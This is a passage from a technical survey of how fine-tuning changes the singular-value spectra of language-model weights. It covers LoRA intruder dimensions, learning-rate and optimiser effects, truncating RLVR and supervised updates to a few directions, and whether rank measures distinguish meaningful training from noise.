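The differences between base models also support this explanation. With rank-256 adapters trained by one recipe, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's matrices, 8–17% of those in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 45% in Mamba and 91% in Mistral-7B. The OLMo-2 and Mistral adapters trained on the same mathematics problems for the same number of steps. The simpler explanation is that Mistral's critical strengths are low relative to the updates this recipe produces, although Mistral may have needed new mechanisms almost everywhere and OLMo-2 none.

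Xie and Alanwar later trained rank-256 adapters on other kinds of data. The table gives the percentage of matrices with an intruder:

| Base model | Code | Chat | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79 | 68 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Changing the task moved a model's figure by at most 18 points, while Mistral's figure was at least 57 points higher than the other two models' on every task. If intruders marked new mechanisms, we would expect fine-tuning on code to produce consistently more of them than fine-tuning on chat, but in Llama it produced fewer.

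### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. By the participation ratio, these updates spread their energy over about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. To find the strongest new direction, the researchers removed the part of each update that lay along the pretrained matrix's top directions. The strongest remaining direction had a median strength of 0.005 times the critical strength in Qwen and 0.008 times in Llama, 100 to 200 times too weak to produce an intruder. This fits the random-matrix example, in which spreading an update out kept it below the threshold.

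They conclude that LoRA crosses the threshold because it puts comparable energy into far fewer directions. Judging by their numbers, the full updates also seem to have been smaller. An update with participation ratio N has a total size (Frobenius norm) of at most √N times its largest singular value. This limit is √385 × 0.005, or about 0.10 of the critical strength, for Qwen and about 0.15 for Llama. Either update would therefore fall well short of the threshold even if it were concentrated in a single direction. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the measured direction is about as strong as the strongest one in the update. If it is roughly right, concentration alone doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

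### Intruders without training

The strongest evidence that intruders can appear without learned content comes from updates that Xie and Alanwar built by hand. They added five kinds of update to about 24 of Qwen's matrices. Each update's total size was twice the matrix's critical strength, so a random update concentrated in one direction should produce an intruder at m = 0.5.

| Constructed update | Multiplier m at which an intruder appeared |
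|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.5, in every matrix |
| 16 random directions | about 1.5 |
| One direction, aligned with the matrix's top directions | never |
| Several directions, aligned with the matrix's top directions | never |
| One direction, aligned with weaker pretrained directions | never, though a new leading singular value appeared at about 0.5 |

A random direction contains nothing learned from training, yet it produced an intruder in every matrix, so an intruder alone is not evidence that training created a new mechanism.

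Spreading the update over 16 directions delayed the intruders by a factor of three. Treating each direction separately would predict a factor of four, because each has a quarter of the total strength. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the number of directions, since any of them may cross first.

In the last row, the update strengthened a direction the matrix already contained until it became dominant. A new singular value rose above the rest, but its vector matched an old one, so it was not an intruder. This is close to the amplification that Hu and colleagues described. Researchers who look only at singular values would see the same kind of jump whether the update had strengthened an old direction or added a random one.

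An adapter that starts in the matrix's top directions may not stay there. Shuttleworth and colleagues found many intruders in models trained with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the top pretrained singular vectors.

### Forgetting in updates of equal size

Xie and Alanwar also asked whether crossing the threshold causes forgetting. They measured forgetting by the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). Across 16 adapters, the multiplier at which perplexity exceeded 1.5 times the base model's had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median measured threshold. Update size could produce much of this correlation, because an adapter with a large update needs only a small multiplier to cross the threshold or to damage the model.

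Xie and Alanwar also controlled for the size of the update. They enlarged it only in the matrices that the formula placed above their thresholds, or only in those below, and gave both versions the same total Frobenius norm. For Mistral's rank-256 adapter at m = 2, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when the update was enlarged in the matrices above their thresholds, and to 39 when it was enlarged in those below. They report this as a 240-fold difference, but that figure exaggerates the effect because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. The loss rose by about 7.6 nats in the first case and 2.1 in the second, a ratio of 3.6.

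The effect was much smaller in the other models than in Mistral. In Qwen at m = 4, perplexity rose by 4.20 with the update above the threshold and by 2.69 with it below, a ratio of 1.56. In Llama the ratio was about 1.5. These figures may understate the effect, because matching the norms pushed some of the below-threshold matrices past their own thresholds. But the matrices above the threshold could simply be more sensitive. The experiment shows that the location of an update matters as well as its size.

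A rival theory explains forgetting without the singular vectors of the tuned matrix. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, treat tokens as particles that move through the layers and gather into clusters. A LoRA update disturbs this motion, and forgetting corresponds to the clusters ending up in different places. In their simplified model, which repeats one attention head at every layer, the disturbance becomes serious when the update's norm passes a certain scale or when the network is deep enough for small deviations to build up.

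In an experiment that added random adapters of ranks 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on general text depended on the adapter's Frobenius norm but not on its rank. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an update does damage by concentrating its strength in a few directions. At equal norm, a typical direction in a rank-4 adapter is eight times as strong as one in a rank-256 adapter, so it should cross the threshold and start causing damage at a much smaller norm. An update can apparently harm a model without crossing the threshold, as full fine-tuning also does.

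Koubbi and colleagues found that rank did matter for trained adapters, an effect their random model doesn't capture. These adapters also aligned with the top input direction of the pretrained value matrices more than random ones would, and at low ranks the alignment grew during training. Koubbi and colleagues' theory and the threshold formula both treat updates as randomly oriented, so both need a correction for the effects of training.

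### Learning rate, alpha and the product BA

If strength decides whether an intruder appears, then settings that change the strength should change the count even when the task stays the same. Xie and Alanwar trained Mistral's rank-256 mathematics adapter at six learning rates:

| Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0 |
| 0.00005 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 27 |
| 0.0002 | 91 |
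| 0.0004 | 93 |
| 0.0008 | 100 |

Some of this range could reflect how much the model learned, since a very low learning rate may leave training unfinished. But halving Mistral's rate from 0.0002 to 0.0001 removed most of its intruders without lowering its score on 500 GSM8K problems (64.6% at the higher rate, 68.8% at the lower), so most of them were unnecessary for the skill. The lower rate also reduced the increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.71 to 1.12.

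The earlier finding that intruders disappear at high rank in RoBERTa may also be partly due to lower learning rates. When Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the rank, they set α to twice the rank and kept α times the learning rate fixed at 0.0024. The rank-1 adapter therefore trained at a learning rate of 0.0012 and the rank-64 adapter at about 0.000019, close to the 0.00001 they used for full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar also set α to twice the rank but kept the learning rate at 0.0002, and in Mistral the share of matrices with intruders rose with rank, from 49% at rank 8 to 66% at rank 64 and 91% at rank 256. The models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison.

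The effect of α is harder to predict. For a fixed BA, a larger scaling factor strengthens the update and should produce more intruders. Xie and Alanwar saw this with rsLoRA, which divides α by √r instead of r. Using rsLoRA raised the share of matrices with intruders from 1% to 66% in a rank-64 Qwen adapter, and from 66% to 96% in Mistral.

That doesn't explain why the high-rank RoBERTa adapters gained intruders when α was fixed at 8, which gave them a smaller scaling factor. Training must have produced a different BA. If Shuttleworth and colleagues again kept α times the learning rate at 0.0024, the rank-64 adapter trained with a learning rate of 0.0003, sixteen times its earlier rate. The high-rank updates also had a much lower effective rank at α = 8, meaning they were concentrated in fewer directions.

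LoRA's factorisation adds to the concentration, because multiplying two matrices can exaggerate the differences between their directions. If B and A each have one direction ten times stronger than the others, and these directions line up, the resulting direction in BA is a hundred times stronger than the rest. This may be why training only B reduced the number of intruders. Before freezing A, Shuttleworth and colleagues set all its singular values to 1, so BA had the same singular values as B. But freezing A also limits what the adapter can learn, which could account for some of the drop.

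The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how concentrated an update's spectrum becomes. In *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on the same models and data with AdamW, the usual choice, and with Muon, which makes the singular values of each step nearly equal. With Muon, all eight singular values of BA grew at nearly the same rate, and the effective rank stayed close to 8. With AdamW, the largest singular values sometimes grew ahead of the others. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) also reports different update spectra for different LoRA optimisers at the same rank in a pretraining experiment.

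A flatter spectrum does not necessarily change what the model can do. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-2-7B with Adam and with Muon. Adapters trained with either optimiser scored 59.6% on GSM8K. On HumanEval, those trained with Adam scored 27.9% and those trained with Muon scored 29.5%.

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues report intruder counts. For updates of equal total size, the threshold formula predicts that Muon should produce fewer intruders than AdamW, because no direction in its update is much larger than the others. If that prediction holds and accuracy stays the same, it would be further evidence that intruders depend on the training method.

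Qu and colleagues also found that pretraining with Muon gives weight matrices a higher stable rank than pretraining with Adam. The critical strength depends on the pretrained spectrum, so the pretraining optimiser may affect how easily fine-tuning produces intruders.

### What the learned direction adds

Trained adapters differ somewhat from random ones. They produced intruders at a lower strength than the formula predicts, typically by a factor of 1.2 in Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 in Llama and OLMo-2. The strength was below the prediction in 22 of 24 adapters, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

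Xie and Alanwar looked for the cause by correcting the formula in steps on 3,992 scans. At first, the median ratio of the measured threshold to the predicted one was 0.80. It rose to 0.90 when they replaced the assumption of a random position with the measured position of the update's strongest direction, and to 0.95 when they also allowed any of the update's other directions to cross first. The remaining error was within the spacing of the multipliers they tried. About half of the early crossing therefore comes from where the strongest direction points, and about a quarter from the number of directions.

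In the exact equation for a rank-one update, a direction crosses sooner if it leans towards the matrix's stronger directions without lining up with any one of them. Trained updates apparently do this more than random ones, which is consistent with the alignment Koubbi and colleagues measured. The learned direction therefore matters, and this is the best evidence in these experiments for a structural reading of intruders. But it changes the threshold by only a modest factor, while the choice of base model or learning rate can change the share of matrices with intruders from none to nearly all. An update that leans towards directions the model already uses heavily could just as well be redirecting an old mechanism as building a new one.

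The formula also takes the strength of the trained update as given, without explaining it. A task that requires a new mechanism might push the weights further and so produce more intruders. The data do affect strength somewhat. With the same recipe, rank-256 adapters for Mistral had intruders in 61% of matrices after training on summarisation and 91% after training on mathematics. Part of that difference may come from what the model had to learn. It could also come from ordinary features of the datasets, such as unfamiliar formatting or gradients that keep pointing the same way, which can strengthen an update without any new mechanism.

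## Does training find a higher rank than the task needs?

The learning rate and the optimiser can change the spectrum of an update without much changing what the model learns. The realised rank, which researchers measure on ΔW after training, may therefore be higher than the needed rank, which is the smallest number of directions that still produces the learned behaviour. Only the needed rank could be relevant to new mechanisms, because researchers identify a mechanism by intervening on it. If deleting a thousand directions from an update leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the behaviour didn't depend on those directions.

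### Cutting an update down to its top directions

For the direct test, researchers take the SVD of each update from full fine-tuning, keep the k strongest pieces, and run the model with

$$W_k = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The most informative measure is the share of the fine-tuning improvement that remains after the update is cut to a lower rank, and calculating it requires the base model's score as well as the tuned model's.

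Keeping only the top k singular directions of ΔW gives the closest rank-k matrix in Frobenius norm. But the truncated update may still behave differently, because a direction with a large singular value may respond to inputs that rarely occur, and one with a small singular value may matter a great deal. Truncation therefore gives only an upper limit on the rank needed. If the top 16 directions preserve the behaviour, rank 16 is enough. If they don't, a different set of 16 might, including one that LoRA would find by training at rank 16 from the start.

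### Supervised updates have useful directions in the tail

Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023), in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, ran the test to save disk space. They fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-Large on eight language tasks and truncated the updates, leaving the newly added classification heads intact. The table gives accuracy on three of the tasks and the average score on all eight:

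| Directions kept | MultiNLI | Duplicate questions (QQP) | Question answering (QNLI) | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 86.2 |
| 32 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.2 |
| 128 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| 256 | 90.1 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 89.1 |
| All | 90.1 | 92.2 | 94.9 | 89.4 |

Eight directions of the fine-tuning update preserve nearly all of RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on QNLI. The model is 1,024 units wide, so that is less than 1% of the directions available in its square matrices. MultiNLI and QQP need 128 or more. Ryu and colleagues note that these two tasks took about 37 times as long to train as the others, and suspect that they need more directions because the weights moved further.

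The MultiNLI figures also illustrate why a failed truncation proves little about the rank a task needs. RoBERTa-Large scores 86.1% when its full fine-tuning update is cut to 16 directions, but Shuttleworth and colleagues got 86.8% from RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, with rank-1 LoRA. Full fine-tuning found a solution that depends on many directions, even though the accuracy lost under truncation can be reached with few.

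Larger models depend on the tail more. Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-CoMe*, compressed the updates of models tuned for mathematics, code, chat and image understanding to a sixteenth of their size. Plain truncation lowered the average score on eight tests from 53.5 to 47.8. They then held the storage fixed and traded precision for directions, storing each number with fewer bits so that more directions fitted. The second column below follows from their storage formula for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix:

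| Bits per number | Directions kept | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 683 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 45.6 |

Going from 128 directions to 256 raised the score by 4.5 points, or about 60 problems, even though the numbers were stored less precisely. The next doubling gained almost as much. The directions past the 128th therefore help this model with arithmetic, though they can be stored quite imprecisely. The best mixture stored two directions at 8 bits, 32 at 3 bits and nearly a thousand more at 2 bits, and scored 53.6.

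Biderman and colleagues reached 58.0% on GSM8K with a rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B, which weakens this evidence that mathematics needs hundreds of directions. The comparison isn't clean, because the training data differ and WizardMath, the mathematics model that Ping and colleagues compressed, had also been through a form of reinforcement learning. In Ping and colleagues' own comparison, training with LoRA did much worse than compressing a full update (29.8 against 41.9). Still, a rank-16 update can reach a score that the WizardMath update reaches only with hundreds of directions.

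### One direction is enough for reinforcement learning, with an amplifier

RLVR is the clearest case of training finding a higher rank than the task needs. Rank-1 LoRA had already matched full fine-tuning in several RLVR experiments, but those runs forced the update to be low-rank. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained without that constraint, then cut each matrix's update down to a single direction. This recovered on average 99.17% of the trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests.

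That figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it slightly overstates the share of the gain from training. If a base model scored 60% and the trained model 80%, then 99.17% of the trained accuracy would be 79.3%, or about 97% of the gain, which would still be remarkable.

However, the procedure isn't plain truncation. After discarding the other directions, Cai and colleagues stretch the remaining one until it is as large as the whole update was:

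$$\Delta \hat W^{(1)} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\sigma_1}\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update's top direction is too weak to have an effect unless it is rescaled. Stretching it to the norm of the full update means multiplying it by the square root of the update's stable rank. In the paper's reinforcement-learning run, the top direction had on average 19.3% of the update's norm, or less than 4% of its squared norm, so this factor was about five. Accuracy peaked at 0.7 of the full stretch, which was still more than three times the direction's original strength.

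Many directions therefore contributed to the original update's effect, though one of them can replace the rest if it is amplified. Cai and colleagues also tested other strong directions individually and found that several improved reasoning, though less than the first, which suggests that they shift the model's behaviour the same way. The task needs only a rank-one update, but training produced a higher rank by spreading a single effect over many directions.

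They ran the same test on other kinds of training. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 as a percentage of the fully trained model's. In ordinary distillation the model imitates a teacher's text, in on-policy distillation the teacher comments on the model's own text, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers:

| Directions kept | Supervised | Distillation | On-policy distillation | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
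|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.5 | 1.5 | 56.4 | 62.3 | 100 |
| Top 10% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 71.5 | 74.5 | 100 |
| Top 50% | 12.3 | 3.5 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 100 |
| Top 90% | 46.8 | 23.3 | 89.3 | 93.3 | 100 |

The contrast is large, but I doubt that rank explains all of it. The same base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 62% on MATH-500 after only 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, so the 2.5% it scored with the cut supervised update is almost certainly far worse than it would score with no update at all. Rescaling is one likely cause at low ranks. The supervised updates had an average norm of 10.75, against 0.01 for reinforcement learning, and concentrating all of that in one direction could well exceed the critical strength.

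Rescaling can't explain the last row. If the spectrum resembles that of a Gaussian matrix, the weakest tenth of the directions holds less than 0.1% of the energy, yet removing it halved the supervised model's accuracy. Ping and colleagues kept roughly 3% of the directions and lost only about a tenth of the average score. Perhaps the reconstruction left out changes elsewhere, such as in the word embeddings, which moved much more in supervised training, or perhaps long chains of reasoning magnify small errors. Until the cause is known, the supervised columns are weak evidence about the rank the task needs. The reinforcement-learning column doesn't have this problem, because its truncated model works.

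Cai and colleagues also had the rank-1 model write the first 20 tokens of a solution, roughly one sentence, and let the base model finish. The base model came close to the accuracy of the fully trained model. This result bears on mechanisms more directly than any rank does. The base model must already contain the mechanisms that carry out the rest of the solution, so most of the improvement comes from reusing them.

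### What the discarded directions do

A truncated model that still passes a mathematics test can lose other abilities. Ye and colleagues tested for this by applying the rescaled rank-1 cut to several RLVR models. For a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, instruction-following fell from 53.4 to 46.7, general knowledge from 86.5 to 83.4 and safety from 86.6 to 82.2. Most of the other models trained only with RLVR showed similar losses. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions maintain these abilities.

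The rank-1 model's lower safety score could equally come from amplifying the direction that was kept, not from discarding the others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 78.3 on the safety test, an RLVR-trained Qwen2.5-7B scores 77.4, and its rank-1 version scores 73.2. If training started from the Instruct model, the ability was there before the update, so the discarded directions needn't have stored it. Amplifying one direction fivefold may affect more than mathematics. Testing the same direction at several strengths, on safety as well as reasoning, would separate the two explanations.

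In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced the accumulated update with its top direction every 10 training steps, so the other directions could not build up for long. On an arithmetic puzzle, this clearly lowered reward on the training problems compared with an ordinary run, but only slightly lowered accuracy on new problems. Much of the extra rank seems to have fitted the training problems without helping on new ones.

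### Equal accuracy at very different realised ranks

In LoRA, by contrast, the realised rank is lower than the one the engineer chose. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained RoBERTa adapters at ranks from 1 up to the full width of the layer, tuning the learning rate for each. The stable rank of the update BA stayed within a narrow range as the chosen rank r increased.

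They also report that accuracy declined once the stable rank of the whole tuned matrix drifted past a threshold, which varied by task and model. They think LoRA works well because it stays effectively low-rank. That may be right, but longer training also increases the drift and can hurt accuracy by itself.

Kazakov and Javat measured the same gap under RLVR. A rank-8 adapter had an effective rank of 4.7 and a rank-32 adapter had one of 10.2, while the failed rank-256 adapter reached only 18.0. From rank 1 to rank 32, the effective rank grew tenfold while accuracy on hard mathematics problems stayed between 76% and 79%.

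Two other adapter designs, DoRA and QuanTA, produced much more spread-out updates than either LoRA or full fine-tuning. DoRA trains a low-rank change and rescales the columns of the result. Rescaling the columns of a full-rank pretrained matrix usually changes it by a high-rank matrix, so part of the spread comes from DoRA's formula. QuanTA builds its update from a chain of small tensors. Over three seeds, the average scores were 74.4% for DoRA, 75.1% for QuanTA and 73.2% for full fine-tuning, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points. So one model can learn one task about equally well with updates of very different realised rank, which is evidence against treating realised rank as a count of what the model had to build.

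In the abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning (2026), Kazakov and Javat attributed the failure of their high-rank adapters to degenerate solutions that high rank makes reachable. The November version is more cautious, and its additional experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that the adapters failed to start learning. A rank-64 adapter scored 73% with batches of 64 but under 10% with batches of 128, and a second seed repeated the result. With batches of 256, adapters of rank 64 and above stayed near zero throughout training. Because the adapters in those runs never started to learn, the results can't show what a trained high-rank update does to a model.

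### Sparse updates and the three gates

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged, yet produces updates that are nearly full-rank. An update can be both sparse and high-rank because rank depends on how many of its rows are linearly independent rather than how many of its entries are nonzero. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, although only one in every 4,096 entries is nonzero.

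Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that the sparsity is partly an artefact of number formats. They found the same pattern, with RLVR leaving 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. But models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that records a change only if it is at least roughly 0.2–0.4% of the weight's size. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

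Their explanation of where RLVR changes the weights has three parts, which they call gates. The first limits the size of each step. RLVR learns from the model's own outputs, and this keeps the new output distribution close to the old one. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them (a standard measure of how far two distributions differ) is at most K, then to a good approximation

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

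where μ is the least sensitivity of the outputs to a change in the weights, among the directions the step uses.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. By Weyl's inequality, a small step can't do much to the singular values, and a similar bound covers the leading singular vectors:

$$\sin\theta_k \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

The norm here is the update's largest singular value, and θₖ is the largest angle by which the space spanned by the top k singular vectors rotates. Zhu and colleagues add that such steps tend to move away from the principal directions, in directions that have little effect on the outputs. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

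The inequalities are sound, but they support less of the argument than the word "provably" in the paper's full title suggests. They hold for any small step from any kind of training. They limit how far the principal directions turn but don't show that training avoids those directions, so the evidence for avoidance has to come from experiments. The bound on rotation is also loose when neighbouring singular values are close, as Xie and Alanwar found in real models.

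### Does RLVR avoid the principal directions?

Zhu and colleagues measured two things in checkpoints before and after training. Spectral drift is the change in the list of singular values divided by the size of the original list. Rotation is the set of angles between the old and new top-k subspaces, whose cosines are the singular values of

$$U_{0,k}^{\top}\, U_{\text{tuned},k}$$

RLVR produced little of either, while supervised fine-tuning produced a good deal of both. In the fairest comparison, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning started from the same Qwen3-14B base and reached similar mathematics scores. Even there, the updates could differ greatly in size, and a smaller update generally rotates the matrix less.

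They also looked at individual weights, rebuilding each pretrained matrix from its top k singular components and calling the largest entries of the result principal weights. RLVR changed these less often than expected by chance, and changed small weights more often. Rounding could produce the same pattern, because a large weight needs a larger change to register. When they excluded small principal weights, the overlap between the principal weights and the weights RLVR changed fell further, which rounding would also cause.

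Their training interventions get round this problem. They froze part of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and trained the rest with RLVR for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests:

| Weights trained | Share of weights (%) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50 | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or small | 74 | 58.4 |
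| Random | 74 | 56.9 |

Training only the non-principal weights works better than training only the principal ones, but by just a point and a half. A PiSSA adapter, which starts in the principal directions, gave no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. These results support a preference for non-principal directions but don't show that they are necessary. TinyLoRA improved mathematics scores while confined to the top two directions of each matrix.

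In another intervention, Zhu and colleagues changed the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing the function the model computes. In one layer, they rotated the vectors that each attention head passes from its value matrix to its output matrix, and built the opposite rotation into the output matrix. In the second layer, they also shuffled the heads. The weights that RLVR then changed in these two layers overlapped with the usual set no more than expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high in the untouched layers.

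They regard this as causal evidence that pretrained geometry steers the updates. A simpler reading is that training makes the same functional change in rotated coordinates, so the change falls on different entries. The experiment still shows that the positions of changed weights depend on the arbitrary coordinates used to represent the model's function, so those positions are a poor guide to mechanisms.

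### Spectra that hardly move

Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured the spectral drift in *ISO*, a follow-up from an overlapping team. After more than 3,000 steps of RLVR on a 1.5-billion-weight model, the singular values had moved by about 0.01% of the size of the weights. This movement was only 2–3% of the total change, compared with about 32% for the supervised training that preceded it.

It is tempting to conclude that RLVR protects the spectrum. The *ISO* team checked, and it mostly doesn't. For a small update, the change in each singular value is approximately

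$$\delta\sigma_i \approx u_i^{\top}\, \Delta W\, v_i$$

An n by n update has n² independent components in the basis of singular vectors, and only n of them appear in this formula. A random update therefore puts about 1/n of its energy (its squared norm) into changing singular values. For n = 1,536, that is 1/√1,536 of the norm, or about 2.6%. RLVR put 1.02 to 1.35 times as much energy into changing singular values as a random update of the same size would, depending on the type of matrix. For supervised fine-tuning the ratio was 89 to 1,364, so supervised training is the unusual case.

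When the team put the original singular values back into the trained model and kept its new singular vectors, the model retained most of its gains. Putting the trained singular values into the original model did not reproduce those gains. Training with the singular values locked worked better than ordinary training. Qwen3-4B needed 260 updates instead of 400 to reach the same accuracy. Training only the singular values helped little, though there are very few of them to train.

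### A preserved spectrum is not a preserved mechanism

These interventions show that a model can change while its spectrum stays the same. Nearly everything these models learned from RLVR is in the singular vectors. Locking the spectrum of an n × n matrix removes only n of its n² degrees of freedom, which leaves room for almost any computation.

The lookup matrix from the discussion of code makes the point concrete. Give each stored function its own strength:

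$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, v_i k_i^{\top}$$

with perpendicular unit keys kᵢ and perpendicular unit descriptions vᵢ. Now exchange the descriptions of the two strongest functions. Every singular value is the same as before. The top-k subspaces, for any k of two or more, are the same on both the input and the output side, so every angle between old and new is zero. By both measures in *The Path Not Taken* nothing has happened, and the matrix now returns the wrong description for both functions. Shuffling the hundred strongest would leave the measures at zero for any k of a hundred or more.

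Such a swap is a large change to the weights, whereas the figures in *ISO* imply that the whole RLVR update was only about 0.3–0.5% of the size of the weights. A change that small can hardly rewrite a lookup table. But it can tilt an output vector slightly towards a direction that a later component reads, and if that component is sensitive enough, the tilt may connect the extraction and addition components described earlier. This would be construction, but it would barely change the spectrum.

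## Do rank measures tell meaningful training from meaningless training?

If high rank indicated new mechanisms, rank measures should at least distinguish training that teaches a model something from training that cannot. Altaf tested this with scrambled text, preference labels that cancel out, and random updates. Most, but not all, of the results count against rank measures.

### The value for noise

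For an m by n matrix of independent Gaussian entries, the noise baseline for stable rank is close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

This is 25% of the highest possible rank for a square matrix and 49% for a 4,864 by 896 one, so the baseline has to match each matrix's shape. For the controlled runs, Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model as the baseline, which agreed with the formula to within about one percentage point.

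### Scrambled text gives the most concentrated update

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and of SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights, on four kinds of text. These were 10,000 instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words of each document in random order. The optimiser settings were the same throughout, and so was the amount of text, at about 1.7 million tokens per pass for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2, over three passes. The table gives averages over each model's matrices, as percentages of the highest possible rank:

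| Matrix | Threshold count, Qwen | Effective rank, Qwen | Stable rank, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 97.3 | 81.6 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2 | 81.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Update from code | 97.5 | 81.7 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Update from scrambled text | 94.1 | 74.5 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 43.6 | 35.4 |

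Qwen's instruction update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the threshold count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the update's energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. Biderman and colleagues were right that full updates have high rank, but these updates are also far more concentrated than random matrices.

Fine-tuning Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave stable ranks within half a percentage point of one another. Scrambled text stood out on both models. It gave the lowest stable rank and put 9% of the update's energy in a single direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. The models could learn little from it beyond word frequencies, and Qwen's average training loss was 5.4, compared with 2.2 on intact Wikipedia text.

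The least meaningful text produced the update furthest from noise, so distance from noise doesn't measure how much a model has learned. This result counts less against the idea that high rank indicates the building of new mechanisms, because that idea predicts fewer directions when there is no new mechanism to build.

A model can still learn something from scrambled text. A pretrained model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences. Removing that bias can improve its predictions on scrambled text, and might take one large change that applies almost everywhere. Altaf tested a related explanation, that the update mainly pushes the output towards frequent words. The strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also did this in the later layers, so the reason for the extra concentration is still unknown.

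### Preferences that cancel out

The meaningful and meaningless training runs are more closely matched in the preference experiment. Starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A control run used the same pairs for the same number of steps, but with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of them, so there was no overall preference to learn.

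On about 190 new pairs, the model trained on real labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and a second run with a different seed and data sample reached 74%. The control, trained on swapped labels, scored 51%, which is chance. Yet the real-label and swapped-label updates had the same total size and nearly the same stable rank (5.3% and 5.5%).

Even their directions were alike. To compare two updates, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each and computed

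$$\frac{1}{16}\,\lVert U_A^{\top} U_B \rVert_F^2$$

which is 1 if they span the same space and about 0.04 for random directions in Qwen. The real update had an overlap of 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with the second run on real labels. Whatever distinguishes a model that learned the preferences from one that didn't, it is not visible in the rank or the leading directions of the update.

A stronger preference signal might have made the update from real labels easier to distinguish from the control. The average training loss with real labels was 0.69, the same as the DPO loss of a model that has learned no preference (ln 2). The control also shared half its labelled pairs with the real run, which would make the two updates more alike.

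### Two checkpoints with no shared history

Another control arose by accident when Altaf subtracted the main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model from the instruction-tuned checkpoint. OLMo 2 1B is an open model whose developers publish its training stages separately. The difference looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update, with a stable rank 7.7% of the maximum, or 4.4 times lower than that of noise.

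But the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, so one can't have come from the other by fine-tuning. The real parent was a separately published checkpoint from an earlier stage of training, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. The update from that parent had a stable rank of 8.0%.

The resemblance makes sense because pretrained matrices are far from random, and the difference between two of them keeps the strong directions of both. A stable rank well below that of noise therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning took place. Comparing the weights directly is an easy way to catch the mistake.

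### Does an unchanged rank mean that post-training is superficial?

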